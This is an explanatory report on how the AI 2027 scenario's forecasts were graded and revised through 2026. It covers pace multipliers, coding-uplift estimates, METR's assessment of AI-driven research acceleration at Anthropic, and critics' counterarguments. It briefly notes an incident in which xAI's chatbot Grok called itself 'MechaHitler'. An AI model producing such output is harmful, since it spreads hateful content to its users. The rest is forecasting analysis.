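The AI Futures Project gives its formula for the 75% pace in a footnote: (2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25, where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. The result is 2027.58, or about 1 August 2027, which the group rounds to mid-2027 as the date for an automated coder (AC). The formula uses January 2027, although the scenario's SC arrives in March. This is defensible because an AC is easier to reach than the SC, and in the scenario's January 2027 the newest AI is already almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. Still, using January instead of March makes the result more than two months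 earlier.

In the February conversion, Lifland and Kokotajlo first stretched the story's takeoff, which spans 2027, to fit a 65% pace, so that it ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then also allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which shifted the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. To estimate this shift, they set the AI Futures Model to reproduce the stretched dates without the slowdown, then added the slowdown.

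The August conversion did not adjust for a slowdown. Its mid-2027 date for automated coding is a year earlier than February's mid-2028, but the faster pace accounts for only about four months of that difference. Kokotajlo moved his own AC forecast only one month earlier because of the August result, and noted that a pace of 60% would put the milestone in early 2028.

### Predictions without numbers

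Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be accurate. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July, was much like the story's burrito-ordering assistant and also struggled to find users. Coding agents caught on quickly, and by September Claude Code was earning Anthropic more than $500 million a year. The story deserves little credit for other successes, such as its account of how companies train AI to follow a written specification. That account was already true at publication, and the graders admitted that it was an easy prediction.

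Lifland and Kokotajlo also found predictions that missed. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at two months or less. In the story, there are also no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo were unsure whether this counted, since users had partly provoked it. A reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best coding agents after about a month, while companies in the story keep theirs for internal use for much longer. The AI Futures Project agreed.

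The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a single collective. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that it would probably have heard by then if this had happened. Some details were about right. The best Chinese AI was about seven months behind, compared with six in the story, and the story's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. But the group thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's security was worse than OpenBrain's in the story. The failed prediction about China matters more for the story's politics than for its pace, because a determined Chinese rival is the main reason the American company feels pressure to race.

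The largest numerical error in the August grading was in the forecast of public salience, the amount of attention the public pays to AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure it showed no increase. The group suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter objected that AI forecasters mostly hear from people who are unusually interested in AI, so the survey deserves more trust than their impressions. That objection is fair as it applies to public opinion, but public attention does not directly make AI more capable, and a member of the group later agreed that the metric perhaps should not have counted towards the pace. Leaving it out would have raised the multiplier and brought the implied dates forward.

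### Gradings by outsiders

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded in October that events were about one month behind the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, while the scenario had predicted 85% for the summer. The model also scored 62% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, compared with a prediction of 65%. A few days later, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on that test.

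This result looks much better than the SWE-bench result in Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, partly because the reviewer counted scores from a more expensive method. In that method, the AI makes many attempts in parallel and a second system picks the best. For Claude Opus 4.1, the reviewer used a score of 80%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5%. Readers also noticed that AI 2027's prediction was about the original OSWorld test, which its makers had since revised. The revision raised one Claude model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered the score of OpenAI's Operator from 38% to 31%, so it is unclear which way the revision biases the comparison.

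A delay of one month is large for predictions that were only four or five months old. If every four months of the scenario take five in reality, the delay to the March 2027 milestone grows to almost six months. One reader calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month when the scenario implied three, and argued that this was enough to turn a two-year forecast into a three-year one. Another doubted that even a hardcore sceptic's predictions for mid-2025 would have been much less accurate. Good predictions over such a short period are therefore weak evidence for the scenario's more unusual claims about 2027.

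By April 2026, a technology consultant in Hamburg had been tracking 53 of the story's predictions for about a year. The consultant's *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Yet the consultant also wrote that most predictions about capabilities were running late. Such a count does not measure pace, because a prediction that comes true six months late can still be listed as confirmed.

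The consultant thought that risks were arriving earlier than in the story. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The consultant matched it with an AI that the story places in early 2027 and concluded that it was about a year early. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched it with a sentence in the story about late 2025, in which learning to code also makes the AI a good hacker. By that comparison, the model was a few months late. Both matches are reasonable, so the example is weak evidence about timing.

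FutureSearch contributed to the April 2025 forecast but found the scenario farfetched at the time. A year later, it saw several close parallels between the story and real events. For example, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, while in the story military contracts with the leading company begin to grow in late 2026. FutureSearch also noted that China had been largely absent. Despite the parallels, it moved its median for an SC only from 2032 to 2031 and still considered March 2027 unlikely.

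### The dispute over uplift

One blogger objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The blogger considered the most important part of the forecast to be uplift, or how much AI speeds up its own development, for which the February grading gave only 17%. Lifland explained that 17% was a pace, and that it was based on comparing the group's latest estimate of uplift with a starting estimate the group no longer believed. Readers could easily mistake it for the share of the predicted uplift that had been reached.

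As a made-up example, suppose the forecasters expected AI to speed up software research by 10% in April 2025 and by 28% nine months later, a rise of two percentage points a month. Suppose AI actually slowed research down by 5% at the start and sped it up by 13% at the end. The rise was 18 points, exactly as predicted. But the scenario reaches 13% after only a month and a half, so the calculated pace is 1.5 months divided by nine, or 17% of the scenario's.

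Kokotajlo made the same point in reply, writing that the line was about as steep as the group had expected but lower throughout. When the group published AI 2027, it did not yet know about METR's study in which AI slowed programmers down, so it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Its estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the year.

The two readings of the 17% give very different dates. If uplift advances at 17% of the predicted pace, a milestone predicted for March 2027 arrives in 2036. If uplift is nine months behind but rising as expected, the milestone arrives around the end of 2027. The second reading fits the AI Futures Project's account better, though the group accepted in August that uplift was behind schedule. Both readings depend on estimates that are little better than guesses, and the group told a reader that it wished it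 had better data on uplift.

Kokotajlo also replied that revenue, which he considered closely related to what AI can do in practice, had kept growing after the February grading and was by then above the scenario's figure. This answers the complaint that the grading relied only on benchmarks and buildings. But readers of the AI Futures Project pointed out that competition between similar models can hold revenue down while AI improves, and that trial projects and supplier-financed deals can raise it without any improvement in AI.

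Valuations have a similar problem, because they jump when a company raises money. Lifland considered them about on trend by the spring, only months after the grading had put them at 44%.

Revenue also shows mainly that customers find AI useful. A company could earn a lot from coding assistants that cannot judge which experiment to run next. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, noted in August that the group was not yet tracking this ability, called research taste, as an indicator, although early results from the testing organisation P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. Until forecasters track research taste directly, a grading can show that companies have the money, chips and coding tools described in the scenario, but not how close their AI is to doing research alone.

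### Why the pace may not stay constant

Dividing by a multiplier assumes that the rest of the story will run at the same relative speed as the beginning. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in the scenario itself. Their forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but after that, AI's contribution to AI research begins to drive events. By January 2027 in the scenario, AI has made algorithmic progress three times as fast as it would otherwise be, compared with 1.5 times a year earlier. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than they had written.

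Suppose that at the end of 2026 a company is two years of work away from fully automating coding, at the pace of people working without AI. If AI doubles that pace, the company finishes at the end of 2027. If AI speeds it up by only 20%, the company finishes in August 2028. In both cases, the company could have had the same revenue, benchmark scores and data centres through the end of 2026, and so the same grade on each metric.

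*Checking in on AI-2027* raises the possibility that small delays might compound, for example if AI that arrives late also starts helping with research late. The reviewer was not convinced that this would matter much, because the scenario has no large speed-up until early 2026. Compounding matters more from then on. Events fall further behind if AI helps with research less than in the scenario, and can catch up if it helps more.

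In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that it would still be hard at the end of the year to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. In August, they still judged that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Less than three months later, on 10 November, the AI Futures Project went back to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

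## Why did they move their dates earlier again in 2026?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, its forecasters did so because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, they made a smaller change after adding a forecasting method that uses AI's effect on programmers' speed. The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was the main cause. After that change, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is secret, and critics dispute how much of the acceleration AI has caused.

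The first two changes concerned the automated coder (AC):

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |

### Faster growth in time horizons

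The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the April change, all related to time horizons. METR had released a new version of its measurements, which showed time horizons growing faster than the old version did. The group also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

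The shorter doubling time probably mattered most. If AI starts with an 80% time horizon of one hour and every doubling takes equally long, reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.5 doublings. That takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at 4, which is 19 months sooner. Lowering the requirement to one year of work brings the date forward by only another six months.

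The doubling time came from measurements, unlike the lower requirement, which came from an impression, but the measurements had become very noisy. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval allows for anything from almost no growth to nearly four doublings. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long people would take.

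Claude Code's revenue also supported earlier dates. By early February, nine months after its release, it was earning Anthropic more than $2.5 billion a year. Researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work, but the group gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed. The median dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier, reversing much of the delay of 2025.

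### Extrapolating uplift

Time horizons had always been an awkward basis for these forecasts, since nobody knew how long a horizon an AC would need or how sharply growth would accelerate. In August the group added a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method tracks the extra speed (uplift minus 1) and assumes it doubles at regular intervals.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The doubling applies to the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, then pass 20 in May 2028.

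The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time:

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

Changing the required uplift has little effect on the predicted date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the full AI Futures Model, delays the date by less than four months. This is an improvement over forecasts based on time horizon, where disagreement about the horizon needed can shift the date by decades. The method's weak point is the starting value, because nobody has measured current uplift well.

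Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. METR's follow-up trial with open-source developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low. METR (2026) explained that cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50 had affected who took part, and that it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, but they may well have exaggerated. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately.

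The growth rate also came from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually capable model, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo argued that exaggeration would not distort this rate much unless it was getting worse. That is reasonable, since staff who always reported twice the true extra speed would still report the right growth rate. He nevertheless chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

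The group also extrapolated the leading company's revenue. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave almost the same date for an AC, which made him more confident. This agreement is only modest evidence because he chose the inputs to all three methods. The group acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they mostly chose their inputs before looking at the results.

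Kokotajlo's final median of November 2027 was six months earlier than the simple calculation gave, mainly because uplift in the full model grows faster as AI approaches an AC. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives his 80% range as January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland put his median more than two years after Kokotajlo's, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had done in April 2025, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group, had a median of January 2029. He worried that AI's unreliable judgement and behaviour might hold back uplift even as its technical skill improved.

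In August the group also began to assume in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This tends to make dates earlier, but it is hard to tell by how much because some of the forecasters had already been assuming it.

The forecasters' model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace that humans would achieve alone. They dropped this assumption in August because they thought AI was starting to make a noticeable difference to the pace. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of that difference was far larger than the forecasters had expected.

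### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data.

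METR had unusually broad access, including to benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future one. But it did not have unrestricted use of those models or of the company's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

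Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the speed of progress. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and strengthens the case for acceleration.

But when METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. It also suggested that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 the misleading figure. Any forecast that starts from METR's estimate depends heavily on which figure it uses.

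METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers have to take METR's 80% estimate of AI's share mostly on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledged that much of the secret evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

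On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's findings into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. A pace of 1.9 is 90% faster than the old one. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, it adds 72%, for a factor of 1.72. The result changes considerably within the range that METR considered plausible:

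| Total pace compared with the past | AI's share of the increase | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 80% | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |

The calculation also combines the 1.9, which is an average over the year since October 2025, with the 80%, which describes the end of that year. If progress sped up during the year, the current factor could be higher than 1.7.

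Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, the model's probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November had been less than 4%. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. The group estimated that 1.7 was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the speed-up had been one of the quantities furthest behind the scenario in the August grading.

An AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 is also a much bigger claim than an uplift of 1.7. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute keeps growing as usual, algorithmic progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for some uncertainty about AI's contribution.

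Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers who work four times as fast only double it. By this reasoning, the uplift has to be between 4 and 9. It then has to keep rising, because the easiest discoveries come first. Cotra roughly estimated that the uplift needed today was 10. Anthropic's staff had reported about 12 in informal polls.

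By the same reasoning, a factor of 1.7 is hard to reconcile with the August forecast. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast to produce that factor, and researchers must work almost six times as fast even before discoveries get harder. Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at 2 in August. With a five-month doubling time, it would have reached only about 2.5 by November. Either the August estimate was much too low, or AI is responsible for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed.

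### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues mostly took METR's estimate at face value, and published their update five days after it. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
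| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

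The first three methods do not account for AI further speeding up its own development. They are cautious in this respect, since they predict a SAR by mid-2028 even if the pace only holds steady or follows its recent trend.

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date. The group ran it with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical run they kept, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median researcher by September. When the group also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the speedup in most of the kept runs had grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

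This filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but it depends on the few runs that were least likely under the model. If the model leaves out some other cause of Anthropic's acceleration, those runs match METR's estimate for the wrong reason and then overestimate later acceleration. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. The other methods offer some reassurance because they work differently, although several use data from Anthropic and so could share any errors in that data.

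After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's original forecast, from April 2025, of about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

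### Could more experiments explain the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, then changed his mind. He pointed out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

Tadepalli relied on a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Even without any help from AI, if a company has twice as much experimental compute as its past trend would imply, its software progress is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Its overall progress is 1.24 times as fast, because software is only part of it.

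He thought Anthropic had very probably made such an increase. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, computing power for testing them becomes more valuable, so a well-run company buys more or moves some from other uses. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated on 28 November that allowing for the added computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If the total pace is 1.9, AI-attributable acceleration is then less than 1.45.

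This is the most important objection to the November update, because the 1.7 depends directly on AI's share. But it is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, without figures on what it did. METR had seen far more of the company's data when it settled on 80%. AI's share also depends on what counts as its contribution. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of the extra progress.

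The distinction still matters for forecasts because better AI can keep making researchers faster, while a company can only move chips into research until it runs out of chips to move. If much of the past year's acceleration came from moving chips, extending the trend through 2027 will give dates that are too early.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Tadepalli's other main objection was to the uplift that METR's estimate seems to require. Anthropic's figure of 12 came from polls on the company's Slack, where staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration.

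In his explainer, Tadepalli had calculated that an uplift of 7 would be enough for an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.6. He later worked out that, with an uplift of 7, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, rather than give up its best AI. He doubted that its researchers would agree to either.

OpenAI had asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of the computing power or 40% of the staff. In Greenblatt's model, losing 30% of experimental compute slows software progress by about 15%, which an uplift of 1.3 would offset. Tadepalli calculated that this much uplift speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

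Asking what people would give up is probably better than asking how many times faster they feel, because it makes them think about all of their work, not just the tasks where AI helped most. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding assistant. The answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 provided, so 1.3 underestimates total uplift. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be somewhat higher.

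Some earlier estimates fall between these extremes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which Greenblatt interpreted to mean that AI was as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considered this very unlikely but wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true.

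| Source of estimate | Uplift |
|---|---|
| METR's trial with open-source developers | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Tadepalli's calculation from OpenAI's survey | 1.3 (on top of GPT-5.2) |
| Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's merged code | More than 2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Cotra's estimate of what doubling progress requires | About 10 |

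These figures cover different companies, dates and kinds of work, so they need not agree, but only the informal polls come close to what Cotra's calculation requires. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that self-reports may be too high. Their forecasts do not depend entirely on self-reports, because METR's 1.9 comes from benchmark scores. One of their methods gives an earlier date without the self-reports. If AI did almost nothing to speed up research a year ago and all of its effect is recent, the speedup has grown faster, and the predicted SAR moves from December 2027 to July.

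### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The survey of OpenAI's researchers suggests that AI contributes much less to progress there than METR's account describes at Anthropic, although one might expect similar effects at close competitors. Tadepalli noted that Google DeepMind's own results on automating research also look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. In September, before METR's assessment, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made a sceptical case about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI.

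Tadepalli also saw DeepMind's recovery as evidence against the November update. DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but its Gemini models then caught up with the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI uplift were decisive, the companies with better internal AI should have pulled further ahead. The argument is suggestive, but DeepMind may have caught up by spending more, and Tadepalli accepted that DeepMind's internal models were probably still behind.

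METR also published newer tests of public models on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure, so another few months of benchmark results are less likely to settle the dispute over Anthropic's pace.

### From automated research to everything else

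Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its findings bear more directly on a SAR than on TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a SAR to TED-AI mainly takes more AI research, so faster research brings both closer. Tadepalli noted that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They think AI will need data from other fields, which faster AI research alone cannot provide.

For example, an AI could learn to design better training methods from experiments run on a company's own computers, but learning to manage a construction project or negotiate a merger might require years of records that no AI company has. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence of how fast AI is improving at management or negotiation. METR's report therefore gives no strong reason for someone who doubted before November that automated research would quickly lead to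 TED-AI to change their mind. The group's forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 has better support than its 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted most of the evidence for rapid acceleration but not the group's conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and warned that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. He had already expected much of what METR found, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar speed-up for months. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

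## How have other forecasters and AI companies revised their predictions?

In 2026, several forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also moved their dates earlier, including one who had expected automation to take decades. Some still expect it much later than the AI 2027 authors do. AI companies have published dates too, but these are harder to grade. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, but its wording leaves its confidence unclear. OpenAI calls its dates goals. In September 2026, it said it had met the first goal and kept March 2028 as the date for the second.

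Five people have each given an earlier and a later view. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before joining METR. Ryan Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, and Ege Erdil was at the research group Epoch when he made his earlier forecast. Dwarkesh Patel and Rob Wiblin host podcasts that often feature AI researchers.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | Later view | Where the later view appeared |
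|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020: transformative AI, median 2050 | 2022: transformative AI, median 2040 | LessWrong, a discussion site |
| Greenblatt | 2025: about 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Early 2026: about 26% | Redwood Research's blog |
| Wiblin | January 2026: fully automated AI research plausible from 2029 | July 2026: plausible from 2028 | His podcast |
| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | November 2026: superintelligence by 2030 | An essay and a video |
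| Erdil | 2023: AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, median about 2063 | November 2026: full automation, median 2040 | Patel's podcast |

### Cotra's changing milestone

Early forecasters often asked when computers would match the brain's computing power. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In her 2020 report, Cotra instead asked how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the brain, and when a developer could afford it. Her milestone was transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

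In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds for 2036 rose from 0.18 to 0.54, which means she treated what she had learned as three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

Her main reason was that she now had a less capable AI in mind. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought an AI that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the other sciences. If people need ten years to build an AI scientist, but first build an AI that makes their research ten times as fast, the remaining work takes one year.

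Cotra also thought that this AI would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it cheaper to train. She expected AI revenue to pay for more research, and she corrected an underestimate of how much computing power a dollar bought. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, but her 2020 forecast had mostly assumed that it would. As with Eli Lifland's revisions in 2025, much of the change in her forecast came from rethinking her forecasting model.

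She was unusually open about her incentives. A large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to revise slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines and kept telling her that hers were too long, which pushed her to revise faster.

Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to Ajeya Cotra's post on another forum under the headline *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, which left out the word "median". A commenter suggested adding it, along with her 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so that readers would not think they were safe until 2040.

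By early 2026 Cotra's median forecast for AI research parity was early 2030. Parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. The date is ten years earlier than her 2022 forecast, but the difference may not all be a revision, because the 2022 forecast was for AI that transforms the economy, which could come well after research parity. Her median for the same test applied to producing AI, including the manufacturing and mining behind it, was mid-2032.

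Cotra's forecasts for 2026 soon proved too cautious. In January she had guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours. Yet she left her estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%, because research also takes judgement and creativity. Other forecasters had told her in January that 10% seemed high, so the new evidence mainly persuaded her not to lower it.

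In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This calculation is conditional, so it isn't a statement of her new median.

### The error Greenblatt acknowledged

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025 and shortened it in early 2026, much as Daniel Kokotajlo did. He explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he shortened it because Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

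He also admitted a mistake about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible.

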